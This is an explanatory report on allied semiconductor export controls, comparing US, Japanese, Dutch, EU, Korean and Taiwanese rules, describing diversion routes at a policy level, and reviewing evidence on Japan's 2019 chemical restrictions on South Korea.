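# Diversion risk in allied semiconductor export controls: lists of goods, end-user lists and country-wide rules

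## How export controls decide which chip sales need a licence

Export controls are laws that require a company to get a government licence before it sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. For decades governments used them mainly to keep weapons, and the means of making them, away from hostile states. In October 2022 the United States used them to restrict China's chip industry, limiting sales of the advanced chips that train artificial intelligence (AI) systems and of the machines that make such chips. Japan and the Netherlands, where several of the most important machine makers are based, introduced their own lists of restricted goods in 2023.

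Whether a sale needs a licence can depend on the item, the buyer, the intended use or the buyer's country. Each criterion leaves some sales uncontrolled, and buyers who cannot get a licence have a strong incentive to look for such sales. If they succeed, the result is diversion, in which a controlled item, or the use of it, reaches a buyer or purpose that the government meant to exclude.

### Chip factories and their machines

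Making a chip takes design, then fabrication, then assembly and testing. Fabrication happens in a factory, or fab, where machines build circuits layer by layer on a silicon disc called a wafer. Deposition tools add thin films, lithography tools print the circuit pattern, etching tools remove the unwanted material, and inspection tools look for defects. In lithography, light shines through a photomask, a transparent plate that carries the design, and projects the pattern onto the wafer.

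The industry grades chips by "process node" or "technology node", a label in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer generations. The October 2022 US rules classed logic chips as advanced-node at 16 nm or below and short-term memory chips at 18 nm or below. Long-term memory chips, which are built in stacked layers, qualified at 128 layers or more. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the US Commerce Department, has since revised the definition twice.

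Lithography machines also come in generations. *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, an early 2023 analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, sets out five. I-line machines were already common by the mid-1980s. Krypton fluoride machines date from the late 1980s, dry argon fluoride from the late 1990s and argon fluoride immersion from the mid-2000s. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the latest of them. Immersion and extreme ultraviolet machines are the ones that matter for chips at 16 nm and below.

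Most other equipment is harder to sort by age. The October 2022 rules identified 11 types of machine that serve only advanced production. Many more types can make advanced chips but are also routinely used to make older ones. CSIS calls these machines "node-agnostic"; a plainer name is dual-purpose tools. They cause much of the difficulty for export controls, because a machine's description does not show which chips it will make.

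American companies dominate the markets for deposition, etching and process control tools. Dutch and Japanese companies together had more than 99 percent of the world market for the main lithography machines in 2019, and Japan also leads in the tools that apply and develop light-sensitive coatings. Companies tend to stay in their own niches because entering another could cost billions of dollars in research and win only a small share of the market. But if export controls force American firms out of China, a Japanese or Dutch firm might find the vacated market worth the expense. CSIS estimated that China would probably need decades to replace the American machines on its own, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. The United States therefore has an interest in what its allies' rules cover.

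### What triggers the licence requirement

List-based controls apply to specific items. The US version is the Commerce Control List, which describes goods, software and technology by their technical features and gives each entry a code. The name is confusing because other controls also use lists. *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China* (Khan, 2020) explains that "list-based" refers to a list of technologies; a list of forbidden customers is a different type of control.

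End-user controls depend on who the buyer is. The main American one is the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. The licence requirement may cover only some goods or everything under US jurisdiction, including goods that would otherwise need no licence.

End-use controls depend on what an item will be used for, even if the item is on no list. The US rule for chips, BIS's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, requires a licence for any item under US jurisdiction if the seller knows that it will help to make chips at an advanced-node plant in China. In 2022 the Chinese chipmaker SMIC had some plants producing at 14 nm and others at 28 nm. Considering only the end-use rule, CSIS concluded that the 28 nm plants could keep buying American dual-purpose tools, while the 14 nm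 plants could expect to be refused the same machines.

The weak point of the end-use rule is that an exporter may have no good way of finding out what a factory makes. Exporters had asked the US government to name the plants publicly, and BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) gives this as part of the background to the December 2024 additions to the Entity List. So the Entity List partly makes up for what sellers cannot find out.

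Services controls apply to what people do, so an American engineer who helps an advanced-node plant in China needs a licence even if every machine there is foreign and uncontrolled. According to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, the allies it surveyed apply such controls only to work on weapons of mass destruction, and they do not count chipmaking as such work.

### Destination, reach and licence policy

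Any of these controls can apply everywhere or only to some destinations. A country-wide rule restricts an item for every buyer in a country. Governments can also add countries. A US rule of 19 November 2026 added licence requirements for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for certain US-headquartered buyers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the stated reason was the risk of diversion.

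US controls also apply outside the United States. American goods stay under US jurisdiction after they leave the country, so sending them on from Japan to China (a re-export) can need a US licence. A foreign product can also need one if it has enough American content or, under the foreign direct product rule, if foreign firms make it with American technology. Congress is considering a bill, the MATCH Act, that would, after a 150-day assessment, extend US controls to equipment from allies without comparable rules; the Dutch government strongly opposes it, according to *Roundup* (2026) by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency.

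Licence policy, which sets how officials decide applications, is easy to overlook but can matter more than the rest of the rules. Under case-by-case review, officials weigh each application, and Khan found that they had historically approved most applications for listed goods going to China. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless there is a strong reason to approve, which CSIS describes as a legal licence requirement that amounts to a ban in practice.

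The US end-use rule combines case-by-case review, a presumption of denial and a presumption of approval. Companies headquartered in China face a presumption of denial, while companies from the United States and a set of trusted countries can expect approval unless Chinese owners hold a majority. The same machine may therefore be approved for a Korean-owned fab and denied to a Chinese-owned fab in the same Chinese city. Outsiders can't always see which policy a government is applying. CSIS pointed out that the Netherlands might switch from case-by-case review to a presumption of denial without publishing the change.

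### One etching tool, four buyers

A plasma etcher made in the United States might fit several entries on the goods list in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. One entry covers etchers with a particular set of features, including gas valves that switch in under 300 milliseconds and a wafer holder with at least twenty separately controlled temperature elements. These need a licence for every destination, with some exceptions. Certain other advanced etchers need one for China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo. Ordinary plasma etchers are on the list only for anti-terrorism reasons, which apply to North Korea but not to China.

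Suppose first that the tool is the ordinary kind and that no military customer is involved (separate US rules deal with those).

Buyer (a) is a Chinese factory that makes older chips. The seller needs no licence if it knows what the factory makes. If the seller does not know whether the factory produces advanced-node chips, the end-use rule requires a licence for this class of equipment.

Buyer (b) is a chipmaker on the Entity List, so the end-user control applies. The machine's sophistication does not matter, at least where the listing covers everything under US jurisdiction, as it did for the chip-related groups that Khan examined.

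Buyer (c) has the same parent as (b) but is not on the Entity List. BIS wrote an Affiliates Rule in 2025 to extend Entity List restrictions to firms in which listed parties own 50 percent or more, then suspended it. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027. Even in force, the rule would not cover (c) if the parent is unlisted and (b) holds no stake in (c), because (c) would then have no listed owner. The end-use rule still applies if (c) runs an advanced-node plant or if the seller cannot tell whether it does. BIS can also notify a seller individually that a sale to a particular customer needs a licence because of the risk of diversion.

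Buyer (d) is a distributor in Malaysia. The seller needs a licence only if it knows that the etcher will go on to a buyer like (b). BIS tells exporters to look for "red flags", circumstances that suggest an item is heading for the wrong user, use or country. If the distributor later sells the etcher to (b), that re-export needs its own US licence, but the distributor, a foreign firm, is responsible for applying.

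If the item is instead one of the etchers that the list controls for China but not for Malaysia, the answers change for (a) and (c), but hardly at all for (d).

| Buyer | Ordinary etcher | Etcher on the goods list for China |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Older-chip factory in China | No licence if the seller knows the plant makes only older chips; otherwise the end-use rule applies | Licence, because of the item and destination |
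| (b) Listed chipmaker in China | Licence, because of the end user | Licence, because of the item and the end user |
| (c) Unlisted sister company in China | Licence only if its plant makes advanced chips or the seller cannot tell | Licence, because of the item and destination |
| (d) Distributor in Malaysia | No licence unless the seller knows of a forbidden onward sale | No licence unless the seller knows the tool is going on to China |

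Without end-user and end-use rules, the ordinary etcher can be sold to all four buyers without a licence. This is roughly the position of a country that has only a list of goods. Such a list works well when a machine's purpose is clear from the machine itself. For dual-purpose tools, the country must either require licences for many harmless sales or let the harmful ones through.

The list of controlled goods also changes. In July 2014 the trade association SEMI told BIS that buyers could already get plasma dry etchers in China, which is grounds for reviewing a control (Federal Register, 2015). In 2020 Khan listed etching tools as uncontrolled for China, but several types are now back on the list.

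### Four routes of diversion

Relocation means moving production or shipment to a country where the control does not apply. When Japan tightened licensing of certain chipmaking chemicals for South Korea in 2019, Japanese firms supplied them without smuggling, from subsidiaries inside South Korea.

Purchase through an intermediary means that a company that can buy chips freely buys them for one that cannot. The intermediary may be a shell company with no other business, or a genuine manufacturer that also intends to supply the restricted company.

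Resale through a third country adds a border. The goods go lawfully to a place with looser rules, and someone there re-exports them.

A tool's use can change after delivery without a new sale, as when a fab buys an etcher for its 28 nm line and later uses it to make 14 nm chips. US regulations treat a change of end use or end user within one country as a transfer, which can need its own licence. BIS explains that moving a tool from a warehouse to the factory that was always meant to receive it does not count as a transfer. The November 2026 rule applies the same idea to AI chips. A data centre outside China may need a licence if it later starts to provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, even though the chips never move.

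Some of this conduct is lawful avoidance and some is illegal evasion, and the route alone is not enough to distinguish them. The Japanese chemical firms broke no law, though CSIS considers what they did flatly contrary to the purpose of the controls. An unlisted company with a listed sister company can also lawfully buy an etcher for its own older-chip line. If it signs a false statement and passes the machine to the sister company, it commits evasion. The seller may be liable too. "Knowledge" in the US rules includes having reason to know, so a seller that ignores red flags cannot safely claim it didn't know.

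Inspectors and prosecutors can act against a false statement, but they can do nothing about a lawful sale until the government widens the rule by naming more buyers, taking ownership into account or claiming jurisdiction over goods made abroad. A wider rule does not by itself stop a smuggler who was already breaking the narrower one, but it can make the case easier to prove. If every sale of a machine to China needs a licence, an investigator who finds an unlicensed one there no longer has to show which Chinese company it was really for.

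## What Japanese, Dutch and other allied rules cover, and what they leave out

In January 2023 the United States, Japan and the Netherlands reportedly agreed to jointly restrict sales of advanced chipmaking equipment. According to CSIS's *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls*, a commentary from that spring, the US government wanted to keep Dutch and Japanese companies from taking over the sales that American companies had to give up. The Japanese and Dutch governments announced their new list-based controls in March without mentioning an agreement with the United States or naming China as the target.

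### The lists since 2023

Japan's list took effect in July 2023 and covers 23 types of equipment. They include machines that grow crystal layers, deposit films, and etch, clean and heat-treat wafers, as well as machines that coat and inspect photomasks. Lithography machines are listed if they perform at the argon fluoride level or better. Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Screen all make products of these kinds, but Yasutoshi Nishimura, then trade minister, expected little effect on earnings. In the first three quarters of 2024, about half of Japan's sales of chipmaking equipment still went to China, CSIS reports. That figure shows how much trade the list left in place, but it doesn't prove that the list failed, because it includes both unlisted machines and listed ones sold under licence.

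The Netherlands started earlier, in 2019, when it imposed limited controls on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines after American officials reportedly showed Dutch leaders classified intelligence about the dangers of China acquiring ASML's technology. A regulation in force since September 2023 extended licensing to deep ultraviolet machines, the family that includes argon fluoride immersion, and to other advanced equipment. The minister's letter to parliament said the aims were to keep Dutch goods out of weapons and other undesirable uses, avoid unwanted strategic dependencies, and preserve Dutch technological leadership. The second and third aims go well beyond the traditional purpose of export control law.

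Japan and the Netherlands have kept adding items to their controls. In September 2024 the Netherlands extended its controls to less advanced deep ultraviolet machines, while Japan added scanning electron microscopes and technology for a newer transistor design, the gate-all-around transistor. Dutch controls on measuring and testing equipment, and on some software for chip production, were due to start in April 2025. Japan proposed another 21 items in January 2025, including more chipmaking equipment, and Thomson Reuters expected them to take effect at the end of May. The latest Japanese additions, in force since 14 February 2026, include modules containing field-programmable logic devices, chips that users can reconfigure after manufacture. METI's *Cabinet Decision on the Cabinet Order to Partially Amend the Export Trade Control Order* (2025) describes these additions as implementing agreements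 made in the international export control regimes.

### What "country-neutral" means in practice

Neither the Japanese nor the Dutch list singles out a country. Nishimura told reporters, "We do not have one particular country in mind with these measures", and his Dutch counterpart, Liesje Schreinemacher, called her government's policy country-neutral. CSIS thought both governments probably avoided naming China to make retaliation less likely. Rules with neutral wording can still be applied unequally. Germany's national list applies to every destination in theory, but German officials told CSIS that EU members and other allies are effectively exempt.

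Japan's rule applies to all destinations, so a listed etcher needs a licence whichever Chinese company orders it. CSIS compares allied controls with the older American policy that blocked chip sales to the Chinese military but let commercial buyers purchase the same chips freely and potentially pass them on. The comparison only partly fits machines on Japan's list, because commercial buyers need a licence for them too.

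The larger difference is in how officials decide on applications. The United States generally applies a presumption of denial to exports to China, but Reuters reported in July 2023 that Japan would not. Dutch officials weigh each case by its product, use, end user and destination. A front company with a plausible story has some chance of approval under that kind of review, but very little under a presumption of denial.

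The comparison with the old American policy holds fully for machines that are not on the list. Dutch and Japanese officials can consider the buyer when they review an application, but the buyer's identity can require an exporter to apply only in weapons-related cases.

### The Wassenaar Arrangement

Allied governments rely on lists largely because of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that agrees which weapons and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) its members should control. Members can usually add items only once a year, and only if all of them agree. Even under favourable conditions, the process can take up to three years. The European Commission says that Russia, which is a member, has blocked important controls on emerging technologies.

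The Wassenaar Arrangement's founding document also states that the arrangement "will not be directed against any state or group of states". CSIS reads this as a prohibition on controls that target one country. However, it binds the group's joint decisions more than its members' own laws. The United States is a member and still wrote China-specific rules in 2022, because Congress had given the executive broad powers in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Most allied systems developed to carry out the common lists, so a government that wants to go further has to find a legal provision that allows it.

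Like-minded states have begun to coordinate controls that the Wassenaar Arrangement will not adopt, an informal approach known as "Wassenaar minus one". Each state still has to enact the controls under its own law.

### Japan's legal powers

Japan controls exports under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949, which the government tightened after the Toshiba Machine scandal of 1987. Article 25 requires licences for controlled technology and Article 48 for controlled goods. Article 48 also permits controls outside the multilateral lists if an export would obstruct "the maintenance of international peace and security", and the government cited it for the 2023 equipment rules. METI's *Update on Japan's Export Controls* (2025) explains that cabinet orders name the controlled items and ministerial orders give their specifications. The government can therefore add a machine without passing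 a new law.

Unlisted goods come under Japan's catch-all rules, its form of end-use control. These rules focused on weapons of mass destruction until 9 October 2025, when a stricter rule for conventional weapons took effect. Japan introduced it in response to Russia's war in Ukraine, after Japanese machine tools and electronic components turned up in the production of conventional weapons. An exporter of certain unlisted items must now check both the use and the user, and apply for a licence if either gives grounds for concern. METI's summary of the items includes machine tools, integrated circuits and inspection equipment.

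The new duty does not apply to exports to 27 trusted countries, which include the United States, the Netherlands and South Korea but not China or Taiwan. METI can still require a licence for exports to those 27 countries by notifying the exporter. The Tokyo law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2025) calls this power the "informed" condition.

METI publishes a Foreign End User List to help exporters judge their customers. Its *Review of the End User List* (2025), issued in January, brought the list to 748 organisations, all suspected of involvement with weapons of mass destruction or missiles. About 110 of them were Chinese, according to a news report carried by Market Access Map, a trade database. A second *Review of the End User List* (2025), issued in September, raised the total to 835 and added organisations of concern for conventional weapons. Of the organisations added, 21 were Chinese,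 according to a weekly trade bulletin from Shenzhen's commerce promotion centre (2025). Xinhua's *China urges Japan to stop adding Chinese firms to export control list* (2025) reported that China's commerce ministry had demanded that Japan stop adding Chinese firms to the list.

This list has milder consequences than the American Entity List, and METI describes it as "not an embargo list". In its questions and answers for exporters, METI (2025) explains when a sale to a listed organisation needs a licence. If the organisation is listed for nuclear, chemical, biological or missile work, the exporter must apply when the goods match the type of work it is suspected of. If it is listed for conventional weapons, the exporter must search all available information, beyond the papers a customer would normally supply, and must apply unless the goods clearly will not help to develop, make or use such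 weapons. An exporter may also need a licence to sell to an unlisted buyer if the sales documents show that the buyer develops or makes weapons.

### Does Japan now have an end-user control on Chinese chipmakers?

CSIS wrote in March 2025 that no ally had put end-user controls on Chinese AI and semiconductor firms, "at least not publicly". The Japanese revision six months later is the most obvious possible exception.

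METI names no companies in its announcement, but Kyoto University (2025) extracted the university entries from the list, and these show how METI labels them. Of the nine Chinese universities listed, eight are labelled for conventional weapons, most of them also for missile or nuclear concerns. The ninth, the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, is labelled for chemical weapons and missiles. There is no label for making advanced chips.

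Suppose METI lists a Chinese chipmaker as a suspected military supplier, and the chipmaker then orders a Japanese inspection tool that is on no goods list but falls under the new catch-all rule. The seller has to investigate. It needs no licence if it establishes that the tool will only check phone processors, however advanced, but it has to apply for one if it cannot rule out a weapons connection. The rule could therefore stop some sales to chipmakers with military ties that Japanese law did not stop before. But it does not restrict a company for being good at making chips, which is a large part of what the American controls do. On METI's published criteria, the 2025 revision is a weapons control that may apply to a chipmaker, so the CSIS statement still holds for Japan in substance.

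### The European Union, the Netherlands and Germany

The European Union has a common list of dual-use goods but cannot make its members control chip technology that the multilateral regimes leave out. Under Article 9 of its Dual-Use Regulation of 2021, a member state can control such technology on its own for reasons of public security or human rights. The Netherlands used Article 9 for its 2023 rules. Spain, France, Germany and Italy have also adopted national controls, and in July 2024 Germany added items including equipment for dry etching and wafer inspection.

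Article 9 concerns items. The regulation has no equivalent of the Entity List, so European governments have to use sanctions to restrict a named company, and sanctions need unanimity among the member states. German officials told CSIS that they would also need a sanctions regime to single out a country. The EU's catch-all rules cover weapons of mass destruction, some military uses and cyber-surveillance. As of March 2025, none of these rules covered a Dutch company's sale of an unlisted tool to a Chinese advanced-node plant if the sale had no connection to weapons.

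### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea's Foreign Trade Act used to allow controls only on goods that the four international export control regimes had agreed to control. An August 2024 amendment added "equivalent multilateral export control cooperation", which would let Seoul adopt a list drawn up by a smaller group such as the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. By March 2025 it had not done so for chip technology. Its list of restricted buyers follows UN Security Council sanctions.

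Taiwan belongs to none of the export control regimes but copies their control lists. Its rules are closer to the American model than those of the other allies, because it treats China as a restricted destination for 12 categories of wafer fabrication equipment and keeps its own entity list. In 2025 it reportedly added the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC to that list. The list also includes Huawei's Japanese subsidiary, according to *Huawei Technologies Japan K.K*, an entry in OpenSanctions, a database that combines official lists.

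That is a public end-user control on a major Chinese technology group, so the CSIS statement no longer holds for Taiwan. SMIC's reported listing would matter more for chipmaking equipment, since SMIC runs factories and Huawei has depended on outside manufacturers for its chips. But the effect on SMIC's access to machines is limited, because Taiwan's strength is manufacturing chips for other companies, and a Taiwanese listing does not stop SMIC from buying a Japanese coating tool or a Dutch lithography machine.

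The table compares the five systems. The entries for Japan include changes up to 2026, and the entry for Taiwan's entity list includes changes from 2025. All other entries describe the law as of March 2025.

| | Chip equipment controlled beyond the regimes' lists | Restrictions on named buyers | Catch-all rules for unlisted goods | Limits on helping Chinese chipmakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 23 types in 2023, with later additions | End User List, for suspected weapons work | Weapons of mass destruction; conventional weapons | Duty to report some technology transfers |
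| Netherlands | Lithography, measuring and other equipment | Only through sanctions | Weapons of mass destruction; some military uses; cyber-surveillance | No chip-specific services control |
| Germany | Some equipment, including for dry etching and wafer inspection | Only through sanctions | Same EU rules as the Netherlands | No chip-specific services control |
| South Korea | None, though the law has allowed it since 2024 | Organisations under UN sanctions | Weapons of mass destruction | Approval needed to export core technologies |
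| Taiwan | 12 categories, when the destination is China | Entity list that includes a Huawei company | Weapons of mass destruction | Limits on investment, travel and core technologies |

### Kevin Wolf's gaps, three years on

Kevin Wolf, a former assistant secretary of commerce for export administration, told a US Senate committee in February 2023 that the trilateral deal would not include end-user controls like the Entity List. US rules bar Americans from supporting advanced-node production in China, but he said the deal would not bar Dutch or Japanese citizens from doing so. It also would not restrict what Chinese companies could buy to build their own chipmaking equipment. He concluded that Dutch and Japanese firms would keep selling China goods and services that their American competitors could not.

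Taiwan has strengthened its end-user controls, Japan has strengthened its own slightly, and the EU had no end-user list two years after Wolf spoke. Most of the gap in end-user controls remains because the machines come mainly from Japan and the Netherlands.

Allied rules also largely leave out the support that citizens give to chipmaking abroad. Allied controls on services do not cover chipmaking, so a Dutch engineer can take a job at a Chinese advanced-node plant without an export licence for the work itself.

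Governments have found partial substitutes. The Dutch government reportedly declined to renew ASML's licence to service its machines in China and supply spare parts for them. Losing that support can hurt a factory as much as losing an engineer. In Japan, CISTEC (2025), a non-governmental centre that supports the country's export control system, explains that companies must now report certain technology deals to the government before signing them. The duty applies when a company invests in a foreign firm or has it manufacture goods, among other cases. It began with 15 technologies, such as those for making ceramic capacitors, radio-frequency filters and carbon-fibre precursors, and later added others, including batteries and displays. These are mostly industrial specialities that Japan wants to keep, and the scheme does little to stop an individual from going to work for SMIC.

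South Korea and Taiwan go further, using technology protection laws rather than export controls. Korean companies need approval to export any of 76 "national core technologies". Taiwan reviews travel to China by people who work in core technology fields, and it has screened investment in Chinese chip plants since 2002. Even so, a Taiwanese research institute reported in 2024 that engineers in Taiwan were working remotely for the Chinese company Bitmain, helping it design controlled AI chips.

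Allied law has changed least on Wolf's last point, inputs for Chinese toolmakers. A component on a control list needs a licence, but none of the allied catch-all rules that CSIS surveyed requires one for an unlisted component just because the buyer builds chipmaking machines. In March 2024 Bloomberg reported that American officials had asked Germany to block shipments to China of components from Carl Zeiss, the German company that makes the optics for ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, and that the German government was reluctant. The United States has since extended its own jurisdiction to more foreign-made equipment, which puts pressure on allied companies without changing allied law.

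### Legal power, political will and enforcement

CSIS argues that allied controls are weaker partly because governments lack legal powers, but that their willingness to act and capacity to enforce also matter. The Japanese and Dutch rules of 2023 support this, because both governments wrote them under existing laws and could have acted earlier. Chinese firms stockpiled machines during the several months between the rules' announcement and their enforcement. South Korea changed its law but then did not use the new power.

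The argument about end-user controls fits some countries better than others. EU governments lack an ordinary export control power to list a company, but Japan already bans exports to named organisations in China. Its sanctions over Ukraine cover 56 organisations outside Russia and Belarus, 31 of them in China, according to METI. Japan therefore has a legal route and a precedent for listing Chinese companies, though it has used that route to enforce sanctions on Russia. Listing chipmakers for their chipmaking would be more a political decision than a legal innovation.

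The decision could lead China to retaliate. China's ambassador to the Netherlands warned the Dutch that their controls would have consequences. In June 2026 China banned exports of its dual-use goods to 20 Japanese companies and research bodies and put another 20 on a watch list that brings stricter checks, as CISTEC (2026) reported; it had done the same to 40 others in February. The ban also covers people outside China who might pass Chinese-made goods on, so China now has an end-user control with reach abroad against Japanese firms, which Japan has not applied to Chinese chipmakers. There is no clear evidence that China took these measures in response to chip controls, but a Japanese minister considering a list of Chinese chipmakers would have to expect something similar. South Korea is also exposed, because about 60 percent of its chip exports in 2022, worth $66 billion, went to customers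 in China, including companies such as Apple that assemble products there.

Enforcement is harder to compare, because governments publish little about it. The European Union leaves licensing, investigations and prosecutions to national authorities, and a member state could in principle approve every application it received. In Japan the exporter is responsible for deciding whether its goods are on the list. METI describes one company that shipped controlled goods because it trusted a manufacturer's mistaken certificate, and another where an employee facing a tight deadline decided the rules did not apply and skipped internal approval.

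## Relocation: moving production to where the control does not apply

A company that ships a listed machine from Yokohama to China without a licence breaks Japanese law. If its subsidiary builds the same machine in Malaysia and ships it from there, Japan's list of goods does not normally apply, because no listed goods have left Japan. The company needs no false paperwork or intermediary, and Japanese customs officers have nothing to inspect.

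How quickly a company can relocate production depends on what it must move. A company with a suitable plant abroad can send it more orders, but one that has to build a plant must also move designs, know-how and production equipment, which the home government may also control. A company can also move only the last steps, such as assembly and testing, and keep sending the parts from home. This legally avoids the control only if the finished product counts as foreign. The American toolmaker Applied Materials paid $252 million in 2026 for wrongly treating such products as foreign.

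Whether relocation avoids a control also depends on the host country's rules. A Japanese firm would gain little by moving production of an immersion lithography machine to the Netherlands, which controls exports of the same machine.

### Japan's controls on South Korea, 2019 to 2023

CSIS bases its warning about relocation on chemicals rather than machines. On 1 July 2019 Japan announced stricter licensing for exports of three chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. The change took effect three days later. The three chemicals are hydrogen fluoride, which chip factories use to etch and clean wafers; photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that takes the circuit pattern during lithography; and fluorinated polyimide, a high-temperature adhesive.

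Until then, Japanese exporters could use a bulk licence, which covers many shipments. Now they needed an individual licence for each contract and had to report the end user, the product's specifications and other details. Makioka and Zhang (2023), in *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade*, treat the change as an administrative burden. Exports were still allowed, but exporters now risked being refused a licence. Japan also took South Korea off its list of trusted trade partners.

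Accounts differ on why Japan imposed the restrictions. According to Makioka and Zhang's revised study (2024), METI said it had found "inappropriate cases" in South Korea's handling of these products, which can have military uses. News media mostly described the measure as retaliation for 2018 rulings in which South Korea's Supreme Court ordered Japanese companies to pay compensation for forced labour under colonial rule. Japan had protested that a 1965 treaty already settled the matter. *Bolstering and Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, from the American research organisation NBR, also presents the restrictions as following from the rulings.

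Japan's motive affects how one judges the result. If METI wanted to know where sensitive chemicals ended up, production inside South Korea would defeat that purpose, because METI would have no licence application to examine. If Japan wanted to pressure South Korean chipmakers, their purchases from Belgium or Taiwan would undermine that as effectively as local production.

Japan relaxed the controls in stages. On 20 December 2019, METI allowed three-year bulk licences for some photoresist sales. It lifted the controls on all three chemicals in March 2023, according to Makioka and Zhang's slides on their study. South Korea is now back among the countries Japan trusts for its catch-all rules.

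### What happened to the trade

Makioka and Zhang used monthly trade statistics, broken down by product and country, from January 2017 to May 2021. Their main method, difference-in-differences, compares a change in the affected trade with changes in similar trade that the policy did not touch. In simplified form, the 2023 equation is:

ln(exports) = β₁ × (South Korea × hydrogen fluoride × after July 2019) + β₂ × (South Korea × other two chemicals × after July 2019) + fixed effects

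Each term in brackets equals one when all its conditions hold and zero otherwise. The fixed effects remove monthly changes common to all of Japan's exports to one country, monthly changes common to all its exports of one product, and lasting differences between country and product pairs. A slump in the South Korean economy, for example, would not count as an effect of the controls.

The estimate of β₁ is −2.111. Because the equation uses logarithms, this converts to e^(−2.111) − 1, a fall of 87.9 percent in the value of Japan's hydrogen fluoride exports to South Korea, averaged over July 2019 to May 2021. The 2024 version gives a fall of 96.8 percent, but only for July to September 2019, measured against the first quarter of 2018 and with a narrower comparison group. The trade almost stopped at first, then recovered slightly. The 2023 version's estimates for shorter periods show the same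 pattern, converting to falls of about 92 percent in the second half of 2019, 83 percent in 2020 and 85 percent in early 2021.

This result is robust. The fall remains statistically significant even if the affected and unaffected trade had drifted apart after July 2019 nine times as much as they ever had before. For the 2024 version, Makioka and Zhang reran the analysis 1,000 times, each time as if the controls had applied to some other product or destination, and the real fall still stood out from those results.

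Exports of photoresist and fluorinated polyimide did not fall, but this is little evidence about the controlled grades, because the customs categories are much broader than the rules were. Among photoresists, Japan tightened licensing only for those used with extreme ultraviolet lithography, which made up less than 1 percent of their category by quantity. Exports of that grade could have stopped completely without a noticeable drop in the category total.

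| Chemical | Japan's share of South Korean imports, 2018 | Japanese exports to South Korea after July 2019 | Other sources that grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride | 32% | Down 87.9% on average | United States, Taiwan, South Korean producers |
| Photoresist | 88% | No fall in the category as a whole | Belgium |
| Fluorinated polyimide | 21% | No fall in the category as a whole | No clear change |

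South Korea's imports of hydrogen fluoride from the United States rose by an estimated 281.5 percent, and those from Taiwan by 144.2 percent. Japan's exports of the chemical to the United States rose 94.6 percent over the same period. Makioka and Zhang suggest that Japanese firms either found new American customers or sent the chemical to South Korea through the United States.

The second explanation can account for only a little of the lost trade. In 2018 South Korea bought about $600,000 of hydrogen fluoride from the United States and $73 million from Japan. Even if American sales nearly quadrupled, the increase would replace only about 2 percent of Japan's sales. The American product was also very different. It cost $84 a kilogram, while the Japanese product cost less than $2. The 2024 version no longer includes the rise in exports to the United States among its main findings.

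### Did Japanese firms "simply" relocate?

CSIS cites "a February 2023 World Bank analysis" as showing that Japanese firms "simply relocated production" to subsidiaries in South Korea, because Japan had no equivalent of the American foreign direct product rule. The CSIS report links to slides by Makioka and Zhang, which the World Bank hosts. The subsidiaries' sales appear only in the slides' appendix, with a warning that they showed "some pre-trends", meaning that they were already changing before July 2019.

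Makioka and Zhang collected financial reports for the South Korean affiliates of four Japanese companies: Morita Chemical Industries, Kanto Denka Kogyo, Central Glass and Zeon. The affiliates' combined sales were 55.7 percent higher in 2019–2021 than in 2016–2018, and their capital investment doubled in 2019. The parent companies' sales fell every year from 2019 to 2021, and they invested less in Japan in 2019 and 2020. A Japanese business newspaper reported in August 2020 that several makers of chip materials were shifting production to South Korea.

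This is consistent with relocation, but it is not strong evidence for it. Makioka and Zhang had only four companies, so they did not attempt a regression, and they call the result suggestive. The sales figures are company totals, so they do not show how much hydrogen fluoride the affiliates made or how much of the missing Japanese supply they replaced. Some of the 2019 investment was probably planned before July.

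One of the four companies does not fit the relocation explanation well. The 2023 version calls it firm M, and the 2024 version appears to identify it as Morita, which had supplied hydrogen fluoride to the South Korean company ENF Technology. The parent's sales fell 27.4 percent in 2020, but its affiliate was the only one of the four whose sales did not grow between 2019 and 2020, so if Morita was moving its business to South Korea, it lost a good part of that business in the process.

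Much of that business probably went to South Korean firms. In August 2019 the South Korean government announced a seven-year, 7.8 trillion won (about $6 billion) programme to produce 100 strategic products at home, including the three chemicals. By January 2020 the chemical company Soulbrain had a way to mass-produce high-purity hydrogen fluoride, and in September Samsung said it had begun using the domestic product in part of its manufacturing. Combined sales of four South Korean suppliers, including ENF and Soulbrain, rose 38.7 percent between the same two three-year periods. The suppliers had also been growing before the dispute, so the controls cannot account for the whole increase.

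The clearest example of relocation may be in Belgium. The value of South Korea's photoresist imports from Belgium rose by an estimated 947.5 percent in the third quarter of 2019. Most of the increase came from a higher price per kilogram, not a larger quantity, which suggests a switch to the expensive grade that Japan had restricted. Press reports said that Samsung had started buying it from a joint venture between the Japanese company JSR and the Belgian research centre imec. A partly Japanese-owned business was therefore supplying a restricted product from a country where the restriction did not apply. CSIS describes the same mechanism in a different place.

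Customers may also have moved production. South Korea's exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose by 506.2 percent in the 2023 estimates, and Makioka and Zhang think Samsung and SK Hynix, which both have factories in China, may have shifted some production there to secure their supply of chemicals. This is the weakest of the relocation findings, because those exports had already more than doubled in early 2019 compared with 2017, on the same relative measure, and China was trying to expand its chip industry anyway.

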